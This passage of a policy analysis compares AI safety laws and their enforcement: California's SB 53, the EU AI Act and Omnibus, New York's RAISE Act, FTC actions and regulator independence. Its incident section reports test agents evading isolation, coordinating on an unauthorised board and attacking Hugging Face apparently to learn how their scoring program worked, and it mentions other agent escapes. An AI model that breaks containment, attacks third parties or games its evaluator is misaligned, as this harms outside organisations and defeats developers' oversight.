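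The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Suppose the company earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, all of it from the affected model. Withdrawal would cost it about $22 million a day in turnover, and after 55 days the loss would exceed the largest possible fine. But withdrawal would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, which makes the threat less credible.

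Even a small fine can matter to a company that cares about its reputation, because a lawsuit by California's attorney general could bring internal records into court and end in a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules. Most of SB 53's deterrent effect would have to come from this exposure, which makes it closer to a disclosure law with a small fine than to the EU's system.

### The Hugging Face breach

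SB 53 did not require the first prominent incident after it took effect to be reported. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with agents that were meant to be isolated. METR later investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring program worked. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

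Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The definitions in the law make that conclusion understandable. A critical safety incident must be one of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or removes them, and this causes death or bodily injury.
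2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

There were no reports that the attack on Hugging Face had killed or injured anyone, which rules out the first and third. The attack could meet part of the second, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and a model that evades its developer's control. But the risk must also be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and the attack was far below that scale.

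The fourth is the most arguable. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the exception for tests that try to bring out deception might not apply. The agents also communicated through a channel that OpenAI had not approved. California would still have had to conclude that the agents had deceived OpenAI, rather than just got past a barrier, and that their behaviour showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials could reasonably have disagreed, since the law does not specify how much greater the risk must be.

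A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped. If the incident had qualified, then counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it in California and until about 23 July in New York. But New York and Illinois use the same four definitions as California, so an event outside SB 53 will generally fall outside their laws too. The European rule is broader in this respect, because a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody is hurt.

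SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI failed to do something its framework promised about containing agents, California's attorney general could sue, even though the state concluded that the incident itself was not reportable. There has been no public finding on whether OpenAI broke such a promise.

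Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and say that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A law with that purpose should also collect reports of near misses. A threshold that requires a death will mostly produce evidence after the policy has failed. Lowering it would bring in more reports, including many trivial ones, which the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to sort. The list of always-reportable events suggested earlier, such as an agent gaining access to another organisation's systems, would have covered this attack without requiring a judgement about catastrophe.

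### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The Hugging Face breach tested SB 53's reporting rule. An earlier dispute concerned the law's central requirement that developers follow their own frameworks. In February 2026 The Midas Project, the watchdog group that also questioned Google about Deep Think, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model.

OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, such as protection against a model that deceives its developers or hides its abilities. OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

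OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI interprets the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model with a High cyber rating also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently on long tasks. OpenAI said its tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

A court could decide what the framework meant from its text and OpenAI's statements about it. Deciding whether the model had long-range autonomy would be harder, because that depends on a capability evaluation. OpenAI wrote the clause, ran the tests and interpreted the results, so the attorney general would have needed outside experts to challenge the company.

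The company could have avoided the first dispute by clarifying the clause before the release, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes the new text and a justification. The complaint shows that the law has some value, because ambiguity that might once have led only to bad publicity now carries a legal risk. That risk also gives companies a reason to write narrower promises.

California has announced no lawsuit, finding or penalty over the release. Prosecutors often decline to say whether they are investigating, so this doesn't show that the attorney general accepted OpenAI's interpretation. Anyone making a similar complaint today would also have to establish which document is legally binding. SB 53 may no longer cover a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework and not in OpenAI's separate compliance document, though a false statement about such a promise might still be illegal.

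### The European Commission's questions

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, its AI Office sent providers their first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says the Office had been very cooperative until then and that the requests show it now expects companies to be prepared.

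ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports how Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described those questions. The Office asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models already on the market. It was still analysing their replies in November.

By then it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which agents had left their test environments and entered other companies' systems. It asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents to the Office, but the reports did not give a full picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing.

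Any law based on incident reports depends on companies noticing the incidents. If the reporting deadline starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, it never starts for one the company misses. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing old test runs, the earliest from April, and disclosed them at the end of July. To get earlier reports, a regulator would have to require monitoring good enough to detect an escape, and then test that monitoring.

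Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that fails to answer a formal request under the Act, gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or refuses access to a model for an evaluation. The Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing. The Office can therefore check a provider's answers in ways that California cannot under SB 53, which contains no right to test a model. However, California's attorney general has general powers to demand documents.

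It is less clear whether the Act covers the incidents at all. It exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. A company could argue that this exemption covers an agent that escapes during a test of an unreleased model, even if the agent causes damage. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

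The argument for covering such incidents is that the duties apply throughout a model's life, which the Commission's guidelines treat as beginning with the main training run. Companies that sign the Code also agree to assess risks during development. The duty to assess risks would be almost useless if a provider could wait until the day of release to start assessing a dangerous model. This seems the better reading for a model that the company later sells in Europe, but the argument is weaker for one that never reaches the market, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved.

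Anthropic's breaches involved models it had named and released as well as an internal one, so the exemption might protect the company in some cases but not others. The Commission's questions about models and locations would help it decide which cases it can pursue. The companies have reported incidents, but this does not show that they accept the broader reading, since they may have done so to honour the Code or to keep a good relationship with the regulator.

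### The FTC and the states

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so that breach cannot have prompted it. The FTC could examine whether the companies' statements about safety were deceptive, or whether their practices were unfair to people who could not avoid the harm. It has announced no complaint against any of them over their safety frameworks. Whether it brings one will depend partly on who directs the agency.

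Virkkunen also said several American states were investigating, but she did not name them or say which laws they were using. States have shown they can move quickly when the harm is visible. In January 2026 California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI over sexualised images of real people that users had made with its Grok model. He did not need SB 53 to investigate, and the case did not concern catastrophic risk.

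The following table separates the steps that authorities had publicly taken by early December 2026 on frontier safety.

| Authority | Requests for information | Investigation | Finding of a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, under SB 53 | None announced | None announced | None announced; the state said the Hugging Face breach was below the reporting threshold | None announced |
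| European Commission | To providers on 24 August; to OpenAI and Anthropic in November | None announced, though Virkkunen said one was possible | None announced | None announced |
| FTC | Not public | Confirmed on 30 September | None announced | None announced |
| Other US states | Not public | Several, according to Virkkunen | None announced | None announced |

New York and Illinois had not enforced their AI laws because neither law had taken effect. Some activity in California may also be secret, because SB 53 exempts incident reports, companies' summaries of internal risk and employees' reports from public-records requests. The state's first anonymised summaries of incidents and employee reports are not due until 2027, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports it has received, if any.

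### Why there have been no penalties

The simplest explanation is that the Commission had been able to enforce its rules for only four months. Its record with the Digital Services Act, the EU law on online platforms, gives some idea of the usual pace. That law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal case, against X, that December and imposed its first fine, of €120 million, in December 2025. If it took as long under the AI Act, the first fine would come in late 2028.

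Supporters of transparency laws would add that fines are a poor measure of success at this stage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. On this view, SB 53 is already useful if it makes companies publish frameworks and explain any changes to them. A lack of penalties could also mean companies are complying.

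The other explanation is that the duties are too loose to breach. A company can write "may" instead of "will", interpret an unclear clause in its own favour, change the clause before a release, or decide that a model falls short of a threshold. An incident can involve hundreds of agents attacking another company and still fall outside the definition. If this explanation is right, there will be more disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex as time passes, but few judgments.

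The newness of the rules explains the European record well, because the duties are broad and the Commission has started with questions, as it usually does. It explains California's record less well, because the law there had been in force for more than six months when the Hugging Face breach occurred. The law's definition excluded the breach, a problem that more time will not fix, and New York and Illinois have copied that definition.

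It is less clear whether the duty to follow a framework can be enforced. No court has interpreted a framework, and a single judgment against a company could make vague clauses much riskier. The attorney general would have the best chance with a simple promise and a clear record, such as a framework that requires a named test before release and a company that did not run it. If California declined to bring even that case, vague wording would not be enough to explain the lack of enforcement. More likely, the state would lack the staff or the will to enforce the law.

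## How deregulatory pressure weakens the rules

SB 53's $1 million penalties and narrow definition of an incident are what remained of a more demanding California bill. A governor can veto a bill and legislators can narrow it by amendment, which leaves the public with less protection than was proposed. Once a rule is law, politicians can postpone it, or they can take away protection the public already has by repealing the rule or preempting it, which means displacing it with a law from a higher level of government.

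### The veto of SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling such a harm.

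Wiener weakened the bill before it reached the governor. In August 2024 he dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in a public letter, and Wiener credited the company when he announced them.

Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Eight California members of Congress also intervened, which Pho describes as unusual for a state bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading.

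The first reason does not explain much. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year later, has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. The second is more plausible, because by then a working group he had convened had studied the evidence and recommended rules. But the two bills also differ greatly in what they require of large companies, and that may have mattered more to him than either reason.

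### Narrowing: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | Assess before release whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Describe the company's own approach to testing, follow it and publish a summary of the results |
| **Shutdown** | Before training, be able to shut down every copy the developer controls | No such duty |
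| **Audits** | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| **Liability** | Damages, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training (30% for repeat violations), if a breach caused harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no clause on damages |
| **Whistleblowers** | Employees, plus contractors and advisers who worked on the risks | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks |
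| **Incident reports** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train could have reached $100 million. A 50% chance of that penalty would have been enough to deter the developer in the earlier example, which gains $50 million by skipping a safeguard. But the penalty would have applied only if the breach had done harm or posed an imminent threat, so a company that skipped a test without causing either would have had less reason to fear it.

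SB 1047 might also have covered the Hugging Face breach. Even if nobody had died, developers would have had to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, for example because a model had acted on its own in ways no user had requested. OpenAI could have argued that the attack did not make a catastrophe more likely, but that argument would have been harder to win than the one about SB 53's threshold. SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk would probably not have helped, because it exempted models that a company was using only for training or reasonable evaluation. Pho reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have gone with the original bill.

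Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 as a smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. He expanded it in July 2025, after the governor's working group recommended a "trust, but verify" approach. His press release from that month, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presents the new duties as a way to turn companies' voluntary commitments into law. At that stage the bill protected contractors as well as employees.

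By September, legislators had dropped the contractors, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed an annual audit that would have begun in 2030. Winshell (2025) writes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed who qualified for whistleblower protection, according to Winshell's (2025) *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

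One change to SB 53 resembles a request from OpenAI. In August 2025 the company asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state law if they followed a comparable federal or European arrangement. SB 53 as signed lets the state accept a federal rule in place of its own, but only for incident reporting. That is much less than OpenAI requested, and legislators could have had their own reasons for avoiding duplicate reports.

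New York legislators went further than California's when they passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Their version, much like SB 1047, banned releasing any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its penalties reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that the legislature rewrite it. The rewritten act has no such ban, and its maximum penalties are a tenth of the original. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and it takes effect in January 2027 instead of 90 days after signing.

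Hochul was able to get these changes because she could have vetoed the bill, so the power to veto can weaken a law even when it isn't used. The rewrite also added the state's rule-making office and kept the 72-hour reporting deadline, which both make New York's law stronger than California's.

The same pattern appears in other states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Such laws have less effect at first on what companies do. Their main value is making it harder for companies to abandon existing practices, but SB 53 does little to prevent this because companies can amend their frameworks.

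### Delay: the EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply. It postponed the rules for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys from August 2027 to August 2028 (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

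The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. Both problems were real. Companies also lacked final guidelines on which systems counted as high-risk, and still lacked them in November 2026. Without a delay, some would have had to comply before they knew whether the rules applied to them.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter calling for a two-year pause in the EU AI Act that would also cover general-purpose models. The Commission rejected any pause at the time, then proposed a delay for high-risk systems that November. The companies got a delay of 12 to 16 months for those systems but none for general-purpose models, whose providers have had legal duties since August 2025.

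For some systems, the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 may never have to meet the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches the same tool in January 2028 must meet them immediately. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

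The Omnibus also tightened some rules. From December 2026, it bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems not designed for that purpose if such output is foreseeable, easy to reproduce and not prevented by adequate safeguards. The AI Office gained powers to carry out inspections and impose recurring penalty payments, as well as sole responsibility for most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. A frontier developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore faces a stronger regulator than before. The delay mainly benefits companies that build or use high-risk systems, not frontier developers in their role as model providers.

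### Repeal and preemption in Washington

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Executive orders are easy to repeal because a president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress. The federal government then had no general reporting rule for frontier models, although companies continued to submit some models for testing voluntarily.

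In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, without a federal safety standard to replace them. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

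The moratorium had more support than the vote margin suggests. Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a compromise. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the compromise had momentum until Blackburn withdrew. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, it would have protected child safety laws and a Tennessee law against imitating artists' voices. Cruz said it could have "passed easily" with Blackburn's support.

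The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists deepfakes, lost jobs and the rights of state governments as the objections of Republicans who rebelled against the moratorium. Frontier safety was not their main reason, and laws like SB 53 survived partly because the moratorium also threatened more popular laws. A narrower bill that spared laws on children and fraud could leave SB 53 with fewer defenders.

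Later in 2025, Republican leaders tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defence bill, but they dropped it in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that some Republicans wanted a compromise that would keep state laws protecting children and preventing fraud, while Trump still opposed AI safety laws such as the RAISE Act. That month Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states. The order could not override any state law by itself, because that requires an act of Congress or a court ruling.

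By September 2026 the federal proposal had changed. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models. On paper, the draft is stronger than SB 53, which does not let California stop a release. But if federal officials never used the power, the states could no longer act in their place.

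Two narrower safety bills failed that month without a vote on their merits. On 16 September Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, asked the Senate to fast-track a bill requiring advanced models to have a "kill switch". *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have required reviews of advanced models. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports, citing Warner's office, that Cruz objected. A single objection defeats such a request, so neither episode shows how a majority would have voted.

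### Who asked for the changes

Public letters and lobbying show what companies wanted. It is harder to show that they got it because they asked.

| Who asked | Request | What happened | Evidence that the request mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Less enforcement before harm under SB 1047 | Wiener made several of the changes | Strong, because Wiener credited Anthropic |
| OpenAI, Google, Meta and eight members of Congress, 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it | Mostly timing; he gave his own reasons |
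| Microsoft, Meta and others, 2025 | A moratorium on state AI laws | The House passed it and the Senate removed it | The request failed |
| More than 40 European companies, 2025 | A two-year pause, including for general-purpose models | A shorter delay, for high-risk systems only | Partial match, but late standards could also explain it |

Election spending can influence politicians even when no one asks them for anything. The political group Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It planned to spend many millions of dollars against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress, and it named him as a target before Governor Hochul settled the act's final text. Other politicians may have taken that as a warning, but there is no direct evidence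 that it influenced Hochul.

Some of the money has gone to supporters of regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

### The case for lighter rules

Complying with a law may require lawyers, security staff and testers, and much of the cost does not depend on the company's size. Suppose compliance takes 20 people at $500,000 each, or $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.025% for one that earns $40 billion. The three state laws reduce this problem by exempting companies that earn $500 million or less from most duties. For the largest developers, the cost of paperwork is a weak objection. A duty to delay a model could cost them far more, but none of the state laws contains one.

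OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argues that AI at roughly today's level should face minimal additional regulation and should not be subject to a "50-state patchwork". Similar state laws can still define terms differently, and courts in different states may interpret the same words differently. Companies must also track every amendment. These problems are a good argument for one national rule.

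Differences between state laws are a better argument for passing a national rule than for removing the state laws before one exists. So far the frontier laws differ mostly in strictness, and a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports an incident within New York's 72 hours will also meet California's ordinary 15-day deadline. The states have kept the differences small by copying one another.

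The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June for specifying preemption of state law far more fully than methods of measurement, thresholds or the institutions that would assess companies. If Congress enacted preemption first, state duties would end before federal ones could work. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until a federal regulator was ready.

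Trump has argued that slowing down AI development would endanger America's lead over China. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones in September 2026. Many of the open models are Chinese. If a law made American companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor, as Amodei has proposed, the wait would equal half to three-quarters of that lead.

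The actual loss would probably be smaller, because companies could do other research during the wait. Amodei also wants tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to slow Chinese developers. The argument is weak against laws like SB 53, since a company can publish a framework and report incidents without delaying anything. It applies mainly to proposals that would make companies wait or let the government stop them.

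Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. His concern is one side of the evidence dilemma described earlier, that a rule written too early may burden harmless products and miss the dangerous ones.

Kennedy rejected Paul's alternative, a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, because another study could cause more delay. Paul's example of prescription software concerns the bill's scope, and a threshold based on computing power could exclude such software. The lack of evidence is a stronger argument against detailed technical requirements than against reporting, because reports are one way to get the evidence. A review clause would let legislators correct early mistakes.

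Some critics worry that safety rules could help leading AI companies shut out rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic spend heavily on models that cheaper competitors may soon match. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese open models were undercutting their prices. Both also think many of the safety concerns are genuine.

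The timing is less suspicious in Anthropic's case than Loke suggests. In November 2024, Amodei said that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", and that public attention and employee pressure would not be enough to make companies keep their promises (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models*, 2024). He could still have had a commercial motive then. But several of the largest companies had backed the moratorium on state laws, so the industry has no common interest in strict rules.

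Von Thun objects to companies writing the rules, but he does not want lighter rules. He points to the EU's AI Act as a way to involve people outside the largest companies in deciding what is safe. His objection applies at least as strongly to self-regulation. Legislators could answer it by giving a public agency control of the standards and setting thresholds that exempt small developers. Open-weight developers would need separate treatment because they cannot monitor or shut down copies of a model that other people run.

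### Moves towards stricter rules

Illinois went beyond California and New York by requiring an annual compliance audit. In California, AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Developers could have had their models certified in exchange for some protection from lawsuits, so the bill was only partly a move towards stricter rules. If the certifier was weak, injured people would have been worse off than with no certifier.

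On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations for new AI safety legislation. Varona (2026) reports that they aim to close a federal oversight "gap" and include safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies. Standards for safety itself would restore something California gave up with SB 1047. The legislature could still narrow the recommendations, as it narrowed SB 53.

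Anthropic has also come to favor stricter regulation. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the company had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois because the risks were still unclear, and that it was now time for "more serious and binding regulation". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) noted that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. The company proposed civil penalties that would be linked to worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. According to Quartz (2026), it wanted state laws to remain unless Congress passed a law at least as rigorous as the company's proposal.

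On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safeguards. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that public agencies or licensed outsiders would do the tests, and that the risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as products. The government could block training or deployment in defined circumstances. States could add stricter rules, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm.

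OpenAI's statement a few hours later was less specific about government. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Brockman propose requiring safeguards at shared capability thresholds, but they name no law or regulator that would impose the requirement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* also says that OpenAI relies on an agreement between laboratories, while Amodei relies on legislation. Altman had been clearer in September, when he welcomed a federal framework with uniform safety requirements, as quoted in Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*.

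If OpenAI later opposes a bill that requires safeguards at each threshold, legislators and critics can quote Altman's statements. But a company can support regulation in general and oppose every specific bill, so OpenAI's lobbying on the details of the Senate draft will be better evidence of what it wants.

### Whether the 2026 incidents reversed the trend

The attack on Hugging Face and the incidents that followed changed what politicians were willing to propose. In 2025 Congress was considering a ban on state AI laws that would have put nothing in their place. By September 2026 senators were negotiating over giving the federal government power to block models, and two of them, from different parties, had tried to pass safety bills within two weeks of each other. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan proposals in Congress for audits, incident reports, pre-release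 evaluations and ways to suspend dangerous systems.

The incidents had not yet led to a binding rule for frontier developers in the United States. None of the federal proposals had become law when Tam wrote in November. The Illinois legislature had passed its audit duty before the attack on Hugging Face, so the duty was not a response. Amodei had also called for mandatory testing before the incidents, although his proposals became stricter after them. In Europe, negotiators had settled the Omnibus before the attack, so its delays and new enforcement powers are not evidence of a reaction.

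The midterm elections in November may matter more. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* reports that sweeping Democratic victories and growing public concern have made safety legislation more likely. Trump still opposes strict rules, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to enact a law without his signature. Preemption is the part of the Senate draft closest to what the White House already wants, so supporters of preemption have a strong position in any negotiation over the rest.

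## Ministers, agencies and the decision to enforce

Politicians can also weaken a rule without changing its text, because someone has to decide whether to enforce it. In 2024 the FTC charged that an AI writing tool called Rytr could produce detailed fake customer reviews, and the company accepted an order to stop offering that service. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the agency set the Rytr order aside, although the law against deceptive practices had not changed.

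Andrew Ferguson had become the FTC's chairman by then. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he said the previous leadership had targeted AI applications only because they had a "potentially illegal" use, whereas his FTC polices false claims. Ferguson had opposed the Rytr case as a commissioner in 2024, so he might have dropped it without any prompting from the White House, but the outcome still depended on who held the office.

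### Why the decision-maker matters

The deterrence condition described earlier depends partly on how often an authority acts on the breaches it finds. Suppose a regulator discovers half of all breaches. If the person in charge brings a case over 80% of those, a company that breaks the rule has a 40% chance of a penalty. If a more reluctant person brings a case over only 20%, the chance is 10%. To deter the developer in the earlier example, which has $50 million to gain, the penalty would have to be $125 million in the first case and $500 million in the second.

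A minister has reasons to be reluctant to punish a large developer. Doing so can lose the country an investment or start a public quarrel, and the minister faces those consequences immediately. The benefit is that other companies take more care in future, which few voters will notice. Before a breach, the minister wants companies to expect strict enforcement, but afterwards leniency looks more attractive, and companies can predict this.

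Economists call this a commitment problem, and it is a common argument for letting a central bank, not a finance minister, set interest rates. An official who does not answer for investment or jobs can more credibly threaten to enforce the rules. But a minister embarrassed by a scandal may instead want a quick and visible punishment, even when the evidence is weak.

### What makes an agency independent

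Agency independence means protecting a regulator's appointments, budget and case decisions from political direction. An outsider can check most of it by reading the law and asking six questions:

1. Who appoints the head, and does anyone else have to approve the choice?
2. Who can remove the head, and for what reasons?
3. Who sets the budget, and can they cut it after an unwelcome case?
4. Can the agency open a case itself, or does it need someone's permission?
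5. Can a minister tell it which cases to bring or drop?
6. Does it have to publish its reasons, including its reasons for doing nothing?

An agency can be independent in some respects but not others. A head with a secure seven-year term can still run out of money for investigators. An agency with a generous budget and a secure head may be unable to start a case until a minister refers one to it.

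The sixth question matters most when an agency does not act, because a decision to drop an investigation, unlike a lawsuit, may leave no public record. If an agency had to publish a short explanation whenever it closed a serious case, readers could later compare that explanation with the evidence and with how the agency had treated other companies. Few regulators have such a duty, partly because a company that has done nothing wrong may not want anyone to know it was investigated.

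### Evidence on independence

The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi turned questions like these into an index that scores how independent an agency is under the law that created it. Other researchers have used such scores to study whether legal independence has any effect.

Martino Maggetti's *De facto independence after delegation* (2007) compared the legal independence of a small set of western European regulators with their independence in practice, both from politicians and from the companies they regulated. It found that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age and its links with similar agencies abroad also mattered.

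In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2018), Christel Koop and Chris Hanretty found a clearer benefit of independence. They studied competition authorities in rich democracies and measured quality with ratings from Global Competition Review, a trade publication. Authorities with more legal independence got better ratings, while stronger duties to account to politicians made no clear difference. The ratings reflect professional reputation, so they may depend on qualities that competition lawyers like. Countries that give their regulators more independence may also have better courts and civil servants, which would raise the ratings even if independence had no effect.

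The studies are compatible, since legal protection can help on average without guaranteeing any one agency's independence. Neither study covers AI. Competition authorities have decades of case law and many companies to regulate, while an AI regulator would deal repeatedly with about a dozen developers and might rely on them for information.

### Six institutions compared

The table applies the six questions to institutions that enforce frontier AI rules or test the models. CAISSI, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the small American testing centre described earlier.

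| | Who appoints the head | Who can remove the head | Who sets the budget | Can it open a case? | Who can direct it | Published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Office** | European Commission | European Commission | The Commission, within the EU budget | Yes, using the Commission's powers | A commissioner; the Commission decides on fines | Decisions must state reasons |
| **UK AI Security Institute** | Its government department | Its department | Its department | No | Ministers | No legal duty |
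| **US Federal Trade Commission** | President, with Senate approval | President, at will since June 2026 | Congress | Yes | President | Complaints and orders are public; it can close a case without explanation |
| **CAISSI** | US Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Congress, through the department's budget | No | Commerce secretary | No legal duty |
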